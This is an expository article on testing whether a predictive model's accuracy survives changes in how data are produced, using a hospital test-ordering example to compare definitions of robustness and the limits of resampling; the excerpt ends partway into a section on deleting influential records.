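# Testing whether a model's performance survives changes in how its data are produced

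## Three ways a model can be stable or unstable

In machine learning, stability is the degree to which a model, or its performance, stays the same when something about the data changes. The word covers several properties, depending on what changes. An engineer may lose a record from the training file, or somebody may tamper with an input. The process that produces the data may also change, as when a hospital starts sending different patients for a blood test or a company redesigns its customer record form. A change in that process is especially hard to test for, because the data needed for the test often do not exist until the model is in use.

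### Models, risk and the usual test

A predictive model takes a set of inputs, written X, and returns a guess at an outcome, written Y. In medical diagnosis X might hold a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and Y whether the patient has the disease. A learning algorithm builds the model from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Judging the model requires a loss function, a rule that puts a number on how bad each prediction was. The simplest is 0/1 loss: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one. The model's risk is its expected loss under a stated distribution of cases P:

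R(f) = E_P[ loss(Y, f(X)) ]

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) explain in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that, with 0/1 loss, the risk is the probability of misclassification, so accuracy is one minus the risk. The subscript P indicates the distribution under which the risk is calculated. Risk depends on both the model and the distribution, so a fixed model can have a low risk under one distribution and a high risk under another.

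Nobody observes the risk directly, so developers estimate it by training a model on part of their data and scoring it on the rest, the test set. The score is the held-out accuracy. *Machine learning for medical imaging* reports that machine-learning studies commonly draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training data. Held-out accuracy then estimates accuracy under the source distribution, the one the available data came from, and differs from it only because of sampling variation, the chance involved in which cases end up in a finite sample. A hospital, however, wants to know the accuracy under the target distribution, the one the model will face.

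The two coincide under the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that every case, past and future, is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that for i.i.d. data, suitable algorithms provably converge to the lowest achievable risk as the data grow. The paper adds that the builders of a benchmark can guarantee the assumption by how they construct the training and test sets. A hospital that buys a model cannot guarantee that the assumption will hold for next year's patients.

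### A distribution as a product of mechanisms

Saying that "the distribution changed" is not very informative, and it helps to break the distribution into parts. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that the variables can take. Schölkopf and colleagues write it as a product with one factor for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

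Each factor describes a data-generating mechanism, the real process that determines a variable's value given the values of its direct causes. For a laboratory test, the product might be P(disease) × P(test ordered | disease) × P(result | disease, test ordered). Biology and exposure determine who gets sick, clinicians decide whom to test, and the laboratory produces the result. A mechanism shift is a change in one or more of these factors between the source and the target. An environment is a setting, such as one hospital or one year, in which the factors are assumed to be fixed.

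Probability theory allows the same distribution to be split in other orders, but most of them match no real process. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. In the causal order, P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude), only the first factor changes much between the countries. Their spreads of altitude differ, but the same physics makes high places cold in both. In the other order, P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature), neither factor stays constant.

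From this they draw the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the mechanisms. This is a reasonable default, but it may fit clinical data less well. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the causes of shift occur together more often than not. New eligibility rules for a study, for instance, can alter the patients' characteristics, the share who have the disease and the relation between the two. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because the hypothesis concerns small changes and a move from one hospital to another is often a large one. But a tester who varies one mechanism at a time should be aware that this assumes mechanisms also shift separately in practice.

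### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Often nobody knows the mechanisms, and all that a tester has is inputs and outcomes. Researchers therefore also sort shifts by what happens to X and Y, using the two ways of splitting their joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

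In **label shift**, the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have influenza in January than in July, but influenza causes much the same fever and aches in both months.

In **conditional shift**, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the same input no longer predicts the same outcome. The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a vendor of health-record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital had to switch it off because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest kind of change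 to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

The categories overlap. Label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too. For example, a fever is more likely to indicate influenza in January than in July. The category can also depend on which variable the model predicts. The difference between Austrian and Swiss weather stations is a covariate shift for a model that predicts temperature from altitude, and a label shift for a model that predicts altitude from temperature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues deal with this by basing the definitions on the direction of causation. They confine covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the outcome, as in their example of card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They confine label shift, which they call prior probability shift, to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease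 causes symptoms.

They also complained that researchers used one name for different things and different names for one thing. This still happens. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) while P(X) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Neither is the usual definition. Because P(Y) is the average of P(Y | X) over the inputs, it can change only if P(X) or P(Y | X) changes. The first definition holds P(X) fixed, so P(Y | X) must change, which is conditional shift. The second holds P(Y | X) fixed, so P(X) must change, which is covariate shift. The formula is therefore a better guide than the name when comparing papers.

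### Three questions about stability

A claim of "stability" or "robustness" may refer to a model's performance under a mechanism shift or to either of two other, distinct properties.

| | Leave-one-out stability | Adversarial robustness | Stability to mechanism shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What if one training example were missing? | What if somebody slightly altered an input to cause an error? | What if the process producing the data changed? |
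| What varies | The training set, by one example, and so perhaps the model | Individual inputs, within a small stated range | One or more mechanisms, and so the distribution of cases |
| What stays fixed | The learning algorithm and the distribution | The trained model, the true outcomes and the distribution of unaltered cases | The trained model and the remaining mechanisms |
| Who or what chooses the change | The analyst, who may drop each example in turn | An adversary who knows what would make the model err | Usually people or events with no interest in the model, such as a new hospital policy or an epidemic |

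Leave-one-out stability is a property of the training procedure. It compares two models trained on almost the same data, with the distribution held fixed. Adversarial robustness and stability under a mechanism shift are properties of a finished model, but they change different parts of the definition of risk. For adversarial robustness, *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) replaces the ordinary error on each case with the maximum error over a set of neighbouring inputs, but still averages over the old distribution P. One of its examples is a sticker on a stop sign that misleads a self-driving car. A mechanism shift keeps the ordinary loss on each case and averages it over a new distribution Q.

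Adversarial perturbations and distribution shifts are still related. Schölkopf and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as tiny, targeted violations of the i.i.d. assumption, and an altered input indeed no longer comes from the source distribution. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) covers small adversarial perturbations and larger distribution shifts in a single scheme, as two very different points on a spectrum. But a good result on one is not a substitute for testing the other, as a small example shows.

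### A hospital that changes whom it tests

The example comes from a simulation in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022). Half the patients are sick. Clinicians order a laboratory test for about 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and the lab values tend to be higher in the sick. The predictor in the simulation uses both the lab value and whether the test was ordered. The difficulty is easier to see with a cruder rule that predicts "sick" if the patient was tested and "healthy" otherwise.

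In a group of 1,000 patients with these proportions, clinicians test 365 of the 500 who are sick and 135 of the 500 who are healthy. The rule is right about the 365 sick patients who were tested and the 365 healthy patients who were not. That is 730 of 1,000 patients, so the rule is 73% accurate without using any lab results.

A rule like this is plausible. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order had a significant association with the patient's odds of survival, whatever the result. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of them. These findings concern survival at two hospitals in 2005 and 2006, so they don't confirm the 73% figure,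 but they do show that ordinary records contain a signal of this kind that a learning algorithm could use. The signal exists because clinicians often order tests when they already suspect something, and they test more often as disease grows more severe, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes.

Suppose the 1,000 patients are the training set, and the algorithm predicts the more common outcome in each group. Among the tested patients, 365 are sick and 135 are healthy, so removing any one patient does not change the majority, and the algorithm returns the same rule. Producing a tie would require removing 230 sick, tested patients. The rule is also stable against small adversarial changes to lab values, because it does not use them. A forged test order would flip the prediction, but that is a different alteration, and a robustness claim applies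 only to the alterations specified in it.

Then the hospital decides to test everyone. Half the patients are still sick, and the laboratory works as before. Only the ordering mechanism, P(test ordered | disease), has changed. The rule now labels all 1,000 patients sick and is right about 500 of them, so its accuracy falls from 73% to 50%. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a close clinical parallel in which an algorithm learns to associate lactate test orders with sepsis, then performs worse once a new policy requires more frequent lactate tests.

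Not every change in ordering does damage. If clinicians test a share s of the sick and a share h of the healthy, and half the patients are sick, the rule's accuracy is

½s + ½(1 − h) = ½ + ½(s − h)

so only the gap between the two rates matters. A hospital that tests nobody also gets 50%. One that tests 90% of the sick and 44% of the healthy keeps the full 73%, even though it tests two-thirds of its patients where the first hospital tested half.

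Checking this rule against every possible label shift and every possible covariate shift would show no loss of accuracy, yet the rule fails when the policy changes. It is correct for 73% of sick patients and 73% of healthy ones, so under label shift its accuracy stays at 73% whatever share of patients is sick. It is also correct for 73% of tested patients and 73% of untested ones, so its accuracy stays at 73% under covariate shift, with the test order as the only input. These figures match only because the example's numbers are symmetrical, but the same problem can arise with other numbers. Neither check covers the policy change, because it alters both conditionals. The chance that a tested patient is sick falls from 73% to 50%, and the chance that a sick patient gets the test rises from 73% to 100%.

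*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that covariate and label shift are arguably the most popular assumptions in the field, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found each insufficient on its own. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) instead specify which mechanism may change. In their version of the laboratory problem, the distribution of test orders given a patient's age and history may change while the patient population stays fixed.

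## Stating which changes the model must survive

No test can confirm a vendor's unqualified claim that a model is "robust to distribution shift". Almost every model makes some errors, and a tester can always describe a target distribution that consists only of the cases the model gets wrong, where its accuracy is zero. The hospital's "sick if tested" rule, for instance, misjudges untested sick people and tested healthy people. At a clinic that saw only these patients, the rule would be wrong every time.

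The claim is still too vague if it is limited to one mechanism. Suppose half the patients are always sick and only the ordering policy may change. The rule's accuracy then depends only on the gap between s and h, the shares of sick and healthy patients who get the test, and it falls to zero at a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would do this, but the phrase "robust to changes in test ordering" does not exclude it. The vendor can likewise choose a hospital that tests all of the sick and none of the healthy, where the rule is 100% accurate.

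Even a model that makes no errors on the source data can fail under conditional shift. Freiesleben and Grote conclude in *Beyond generalization* (2023) that asking for robustness to every possible change makes little sense, because performance will always drop under some deployment distribution. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) that training cannot find the predictor with the best worst-case performance without limits on how the environments may differ. Some shifts are mild enough for a model to handle, but Yu, Liu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) that one model can hardly handle all such shifts at once.

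### What a testable claim contains

Freiesleben and Grote, who write as philosophers of science, offer a definition that a tester can work with. They call the thing that should stay stable the robustness target (which is unrelated to the target distribution) and the thing that may change the modifier. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the robustness target may move. A robustness target T is robust to a modifier M if

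for every m in the domain: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures the difference between T before and after somebody sets M to m, and α is the tolerance. The do(·) notation comes from research on causation and marks an intervention on M rather than an observation that M equals m. The condition requires only that T would stay within α of its original value if somebody intervened, so nobody has to carry out the intervention.

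For a deployed classifier, T is usually its accuracy and M is usually the distribution of the data it is used on. The tolerance depends on the model's use. In Freiesleben and Grote's example, a model that supports clinical decisions needs a smaller tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The domain needs more unpacking, because it combines three decisions: which mechanisms may change, which stay fixed, and how large the change may be. Subbaswamy and colleagues separate the first two by sorting the variables into groups. Z holds the variables whose distribution stays fixed, W those whose distribution given Z may change, and V the rest. The joint distribution is then

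P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z)

and the tester replaces only the middle factor. In their laboratory problem, W is the test order and Z the patient's age and history. In an experiment with a real diagnostic model, the choice made a visible difference. When they let the whole distribution of inputs shift, the worst case they found had a very different age distribution from the original data. When they let only test ordering shift, the ages stayed as they were. A hospital with a new ordering policy and the same patients needs the result for test ordering.

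Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, provides evidence that a result for one mechanism does not carry over to others. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits each step of that process into five parts that can change, including what the program observes and how its surroundings respond. In published benchmarks and the paper's own small simulations, the ranking of methods depended on which part changed, and no method came first under every change.

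Whether a rule survives a change depends on the performance measure as much as on the mechanism. If a hospital tests 90% of the sick and 44% of the healthy, the rule's accuracy stays at 73%. But per 1,000 patients, the number of sick people the rule misses falls from 135 to 50, and the number of false alarms rises from 135 to 220.

A testable claim must specify the model, the performance measure, the mechanisms that may change, the mechanisms that stay fixed, the size of the change and the loss the user will tolerate. Researchers still disagree about how to turn these elements into a definition, mainly because many targets may fit the same description.

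### One named target, or the worst of many

The simplest definition uses a single target distribution Q. Writing R_Q(f) for the risk of model f under Q, and τ for the tolerated loss, the claim is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + τ

This claim is easy to understand, and enough labelled data from Q will show whether it is true. It suits a hospital that knows its new policy. But it covers only that policy, so a vendor with 200 customers would need a separate claim for each.

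Worst-case risk covers a whole set U of targets with one number:

R_U(f) = max over Q in U of R_Q(f)

A common choice of U is every distribution within some distance of the source. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses U = {Q : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ}, where the divergence D measures how much Q differs from P, and ρ is the largest difference allowed. Worst-case risk is appealing because nobody has to estimate how likely each target is, and a bound on it applies to every target in U. Freiesleben and Grote's definition likewise counts all changes in the domain equally, and a single failure makes the claim false.

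The drawback is that the worst case might never happen. Suppose a tester allows s to lie anywhere between 60% and 100%, and h anywhere between 10% and 100%. The rule's worst accuracy is 30%, at a hospital that tests 60% of the sick and all of the healthy. If the tester adds that clinicians never test the healthy at a higher rate than the sick, the worst accuracy rises to 50%, though the model and the data are the same. A set defined by a divergence reflects no such clinical knowledge unless somebody adds it. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) warn in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* that worst-case changes may be too conservative for many real applications.

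Developers who train for the worst case can lose performance elsewhere if they are too cautious. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* reports that its robust models gave up some average performance for lower losses on difficult subpopulations, and it offers no general guarantee of better results under shifts that are not the worst case. The source data also may not determine the worst-case risk when the target contains kinds of shift never seen in training. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) proposes a substitute for that risk that remains well defined, but works it out only for linear models.

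### The smallest shift that does the damage

Instead of fixing the size of the shift and asking about the loss, a tester can fix the loss and ask about the shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define stability as

I_y(P) = min { D_KL(Q‖P) : R_Q(f) ≥ y }

The threshold y is the level of risk the user will not accept. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q puts more weight on cases that are rare under P. A large I_y means that only a large shift can push the risk up to y.

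Namkoong and colleagues argue that this definition is practical because engineers usually know how much error or financial loss they can tolerate, while few could say what a divergence of 0.1 means. They compare this approach to the way researchers defended the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. An unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain that finding away.

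In the hospital example, the smallest shift that lowers the rule's accuracy from 73% to 50% has a divergence of 0.119, using natural logarithms. It corresponds to a hospital that tests half of the sick and half of the healthy at random. Testing everyone also lowers accuracy to 50%, but its divergence from the source is 0.812. A tester who dismissed all shifts above 0.5 as too large to worry about would therefore ignore universal testing, which a hospital might well introduce, and still consider random testing, which a hospital would almost certainly not introduce. The tester still has to judge which shifts are plausible, but does so after the calculation instead of before it, and should consider the shift itself as well as its size.

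The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also infinite whenever Q contains cases that are impossible under P. If a new laboratory machine reports values that the old one never produced, the divergence is infinite whether those values differ slightly or greatly from the old ones. Namkoong and colleagues think this restriction matters little in practice, because they apply the measure to losses, which often have a long continuous range. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) addresses it directly by penalizing two kinds of change, moving a data point to new values and giving it more weight. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, determine the relative sizes of the penalties. An infinite θ₁ allows only reweighting, and an infinite θ₂ allows only new values. The tester must still choose both settings, and so decide how serious a wrong measurement is compared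 with a change in the mix of patients.

### Averages over environments

If some environments are much more likely than others, it seems wasteful to treat them all alike. The average-case definition assumes a probability distribution Π over environments e and takes

R_avg(f) = E_{e∼Π}[ R_e(f) ]

Averaging over possible hospitals gives improbable ones little influence, so the average can hide rare failures, though it matches what a vendor with many customers would experience overall. Suppose there are 100 hospitals of equal size, of which 95 keep the old ordering policy and five test everyone. The rule's average accuracy is 71.85%, about one percentage point below its source accuracy, even though it does no better than a coin toss at the five hospitals that test everyone.

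Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise. Their quantile risk is the smallest t for which a randomly drawn environment has a risk of at most t with probability at least α:

R_α(f) = min { t : Pr_{e∼Π}( R_e(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α }

At α = 1 the quantile risk is the worst case, ignoring environments of probability zero, and at α = 0.5 it is the median. The user can choose how cautious to be by setting α, which is easy to explain. Among the 100 hospitals, however, the quantile risk is 27% at α = 0.95 and 50% at α = 0.96. When few environments fail, a small change in α can change the result a lot. Estimating the quantile risk precisely also takes data from many environments.

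Both definitions need Π, which may not always exist. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats an environment as an index that the experimenter chooses, such as a laboratory or a time period, and holds that where no distribution over environments is available, "none should be invented". Freiesleben and Grote similarly doubt that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to deployment distributions. But Jeong and Rothenhäusler argue that many real differences between data sets look random because they come from many small, unintended changes. Their example is a replication study, in which a second team follows the same protocol and still gets slightly different data. Treating differences as random seems reasonable for small discrepancies between laboratories, but less convincing for a new hospital policy, which somebody adopts deliberately and all at once.

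### Invariance across environments

The remaining definition does without both probabilities and distances. It asks whether the relation between the outcome and some chosen set of inputs X_S is the same everywhere:

P_e(Y | X_S) = P_e′(Y | X_S) for all environments e and e′

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) assumes that this equality holds when X_S contains the causes of Y, however the distribution of the inputs changes. If the assumption is right, it gives a reason to expect the relation to hold in an unseen environment, which a list of good test results does not.

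The assumption fails if the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (2022) notes that this may well happen in practice, and looks for other relations that stay constant when it does. Some researchers require only that the average of Y given X_S stay the same. Jeong and Rothenhäusler raise the broader concern that there may be no invariant relation to find if small changes affect every part of the distribution.

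Invariance also doesn't guarantee good performance. When only the ordering policy changes, 50% of patients are sick in every environment. The empty set of inputs is therefore invariant, and a model that always predicts "sick" stays 50% accurate. Adding the test order as an input raises accuracy in the source to 73%, but the model is no longer invariant. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) find the same conflict more generally in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. In their analysis, how much average performance a user should give up for stability depends on how worried the user is about large shifts.

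### Stable predictions and stable parameters

All the definitions of risk above concern performance. Some papers on robustness measure something else, and their results do not transfer automatically.

One alternative is to monitor whether predictions stay stable, but this can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. At the hospital that tests 90% of the sick and 44% of the healthy, the rule labels 67% of patients sick, up from 50%, but its accuracy does not change. Conversely, if P(Y | X) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, a model still produces the same mix of predictions, but more of them may be wrong.

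Complete stability of predictions is not desirable. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a classifier of handwritten digits that must give the same label to any two realistic images within a fixed small distance of each other. If any realistic image can be gradually morphed into any other without leaving the realistic ones, then an image that the model labels "2" can be turned into an image of a 3 in steps within that distance. The label cannot change at any step, so the model must label the 3 as "2" as well. Only a model that gives every realistic image the same label can meet the requirement.

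Statisticians often care whether a parameter, such as the slope of a fitted line, is stable. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how small a shift in the data distribution P could make a parameter zero, beyond which its sign may change. The s-value is the largest value of exp(−D_KL(Q‖P)) among distributions Q under which the parameter is zero, so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. They apply it to Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with nearly identical fitted lines. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.00217 in each, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. They suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning, and only the second data set exceeds that threshold. The s-value is useful for judging whether a finding will replicate, but it does not bound prediction error, because outcomes can scatter more widely around a line whose slope has not changed.

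*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects to using accuracy to measure robustness to covariate shift, on the grounds that the practice lacks a theoretical justification. This may be a fair criticism of accuracy as a measure of stability alone, but a hospital also needs to know how many patients the model will misdiagnose.

### Why the size of the drop can mislead

A poor model can satisfy a claim that limits only the loss of performance, because it may have little performance to lose. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with models that predict where road users will move next. They took about 45,000 driving scenes and held out the 15% most relevant to the self-driving car's safety. They measured error as the distance between a road user's actual end point and the nearest of six predicted ones.

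A deliberately simple model, which used only the car's own past path, had an error of 10.96 metres on familiar scenes and 11.29 metres on held-out ones, an increase of 3%. The error of a more capable model, AutoBot, rose 21%, from 2.76 to 3.35 metres. AutoBot's error on the held-out scenes was still less than a third of the simple model's, although the simple model looks far more robust when judged by relative increase in error.

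In another test, Navarro and colleagues held out scenes with unusual road layouts. The simple model's error fell from 8.04 to 7.68 metres, while AutoBot's rose from 2.53 to 3.46. The held-out roads were mostly long and straight, which presumably suited the simple model, whose only input was the car's past motion. A change in error thus depends on how hard the new cases are as well as how fragile the model is.

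They therefore report two scores, quality and stability. Each divides a reference error by the model's own error, so higher is better, and combines the ratios for familiar and held-out scenes with a geometric mean, √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-out scenes). The reference for quality is the simple model, and the reference for stability is the evaluated model trained and tested on a random split of the data. Over the three shifts in the benchmark, the simple model has the highest stability and the lowest quality, and the stability ranking is nearly the reverse of the quality ranking. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the choice of reference model. A user with a specific job for the model can avoid that dependence by setting a minimum level of performance in ordinary units, alongside the tolerated loss.

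### A complete claim for the hospital

Suppose the hospital expects its clinicians to order more tests but does not know how many more. It could ask the vendor to guarantee the following.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | The rule "sick if tested, healthy otherwise", with no retraining |
| Performance measure | Accuracy over all patients |
| May change | The ordering mechanism, P(test ordered \| disease) |
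| Stays fixed | The share of patients who are sick, at 50%, and the way the laboratory produces results |
| Size of change | Any policy that tests at least 73% of the sick and at least 27% of the healthy, and never tests the healthy at a higher rate than the sick |
| Tolerated loss | Five percentage points under the worst such policy, so that accuracy never falls below 68% |

This claim is testable, and it is false, because the permitted policies include testing everyone, which lowers accuracy to 50%. The formula for the rule's accuracy shows that accuracy stays at 68% or more only if ½ + ½(s − h) ≥ 0.68, which requires s to exceed h by at least 36 percentage points. The vendor can therefore truthfully guarantee 68% accuracy for any policy that tests at least 73% of the sick and at most 37% of the healthy, provided that half the patients are still sick. A hospital that plans to test everyone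 can then see that the guarantee does not apply to it.

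## What resampling can and cannot show

A vendor asked to back up a guarantee like this one will probably already have some evidence of stability. It may have cross-validated the model, put a confidence interval around its accuracy, or checked that no single patient's record makes much difference. All these checks reuse data from the source distribution. They help determine whether the measured 73% was luck, which the hospital needs to know. They cannot show how the model would perform under a new ordering policy, because the vendor collected all its records under the old one.

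### What a margin of error covers

Suppose the vendor scores the "sick if tested" rule on 10,000 held-out patients and it is right about 7,300 of them. If the patients are independent draws from one distribution, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true source accuracy, is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0044

or 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 72.1% to 73.9%. If the vendor kept drawing new samples from the same distribution, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true source accuracy. Removing one patient matters even less. It moves the score by about 0.003 points if the rule was right about that patient and 0.007 points if it was wrong. Universal testing lowers accuracy by 23 points, or 52 standard errors.

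The bootstrap estimates the same spread without a formula. The analyst draws 10,000 patients with replacement from the existing 10,000, so some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the accuracy and repeats the process many times. The results have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into parts, often ten, trains the model on all but one, and scores it on the part left out. This is repeated until each part has been left out once, which makes good use of scarce data. But if the analyst divides the hospital's records at random, each part has roughly the same ordering pattern as the rest, and the rule scores close to 73% on all ten.

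The sampling error that resampling estimates limits what any later test can detect. With only 100 test patients, the standard error would be 4.4 points, so a five-point loss, the most the hospital was willing to tolerate, would be hard to tell from chance.

### From leave-one-out stability to a guarantee

Leave-one-out error is cross-validation with as many parts as there are examples. Write S for a training set of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, f_S for the model the algorithm builds from it, and f_S∖i for the model it builds without zᵢ. Then

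R_loo = (1/n) × Σᵢ loss(f_S∖i, zᵢ)

In the group of 1,000 patients introduced earlier, leaving out any one patient produces the same rule, so the leave-one-out error equals the training error of 27%.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, worked out when such an estimate deserves trust. They say that an algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every i and every possible case z,

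|loss(f_S, z) − loss(f_S∖i, z)| ≤ β

A small β means that no single example ever matters much. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training set,

R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √( ln(1/p) / 2n )

where R is the model's risk and R_emp its average loss on the training data. A nearly identical bound holds for the leave-one-out error, with β in place of 2β.

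The bound is useful only if β shrinks about as fast as 1/n. With M = 1, β = 1/n and p = 5%, the risk exceeds the training error by at most 0.061 for 10,000 examples and 0.006 for a million. If β shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, the last term never falls below 4.9, so the bound is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Replace one training patient, zᵢ, with a new patient, z′ᵢ, from the same distribution, and retrain. On average, the original model's loss on zᵢ equals the retrained model's loss on z′ᵢ. Each is a model's loss on a patient it trained on, and the two patients are interchangeable.
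2. The average gap between risk and training error is therefore the average difference between two losses on z′ᵢ: that of the original model, which did not train on this patient, and that of the retrained model, which did. One removal and one addition separate the two training sets, so the average gap is at most 2β.
3. A particular training set could still be unlucky. But replacing one patient changes the gap by at most 4β + M/n, and McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity can stray from its average when it depends only slightly on each of many independent draws. The chance that the gap exceeds its average by more than t is at most exp(−2nt² / (4nβ + M)²).
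4. Setting this chance equal to p and solving for t gives the last term of the bound.

Step 1 fails if the new patient comes from a different distribution, because the two patients are then no longer interchangeable. Step 3 also requires independent draws. R is the risk under the source distribution P, so bounding the risk under a target Q requires adding R_Q(f) − R_P(f), which β does not limit. An algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the rule "sick if tested" has a β of zero, the most stable possible. With 10,000 patients, the bound puts its source risk at most 1.2 points above its training error, with 95% confidence, but universal testing raises its risk by 23 points.

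Uniform stability is also hard to satisfy. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that with 0/1 loss, β can only be 0 or 1, because changing a prediction moves the loss from one to the other. The algorithm that predicts the more common outcome in each group has β = 1 even though its present training set is 230 patients away from a tie, because the definition covers every training set, including those where one patient decides the majority. For classifiers, they therefore work with the numerical score behind each prediction and a loss that changes gradually. This gives useful bounds for algorithms that penalize complicated models, such as support vector machines, for which β is at most a constant divided by λn, where λ is the strength of the penalty. It gives no useful bounds for algorithms that only minimize training error.

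### Why experiments can rarely confirm stability

Mathematicians can prove stability for simple algorithms. For a complicated one, the obvious alternative is to run it on many datasets and see how much its output changes. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied how much a tester can learn this way. Uniform stability concerns every possible dataset, so they chose a weaker property. It requires that when the algorithm trains on n examples from a distribution P, dropping one changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most q.

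Their tester may run the algorithm on real, resampled or invented data, but cannot analyse its workings. The test must also be valid without any assumptions, so whatever the algorithm and the distribution, an unstable combination may pass with probability at most α. Kim and Barber proved that a stable algorithm then passes with probability at most

α × ( (1 − q\*) / (1 − q) )^κ

where q\* is the true probability of a large change and κ is, roughly, the number of separate batches of n labelled examples the tester has. Let α and q both be 10%, and take a perfectly stable algorithm, with q\* = 0. A tester with one batch can pass it at most 11% of the time, hardly more often than an unstable algorithm may pass. With ten batches the figure is 29%, and it takes 22 batches to reach 100%. To confirm stability at the size of a 10,000-patient training set, the tester could need about 220,000 labelled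 patients.

More computing does not help. For a perfectly stable algorithm and a whole number of batches, a simple test already reaches the limit by training on each batch with and without its last example and counting the large changes. Bootstrapping cannot improve on this test, because a second algorithm could behave like the first unless its training data contain one particular rare value, in which case it returns wild predictions. A tester whose data lack that value cannot tell the two algorithms apart, and resampling the data will not produce that value. Even knowing that the algorithm returns only linear models barely raises the limit. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) finds that testing remains hard for testers with a limited budget for training models, even if they can read the formula of each fitted model.

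These limits apply when inputs or outcomes are continuous. They do not cover the hospital's rule, where both are binary and anyone can count how many patients separate the data from a tie. Kim and Barber also suggest that stability may be easier to test for the dataset in hand, but they leave that question open. Still, the obstacle they identify is a value that the available data do not contain. A mechanism shift can make this problem worse, since something absent from the source data may be common at the target.

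### Deleting the records that matter most

Standard errors describe how much a result would vary if chance decided which records were missing. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, examine how much it can change when an analyst deletes a small fraction of records chosen to change it most. This method lies between resampling and a test for shift, because the reduced dataset can represent a slightly different population.

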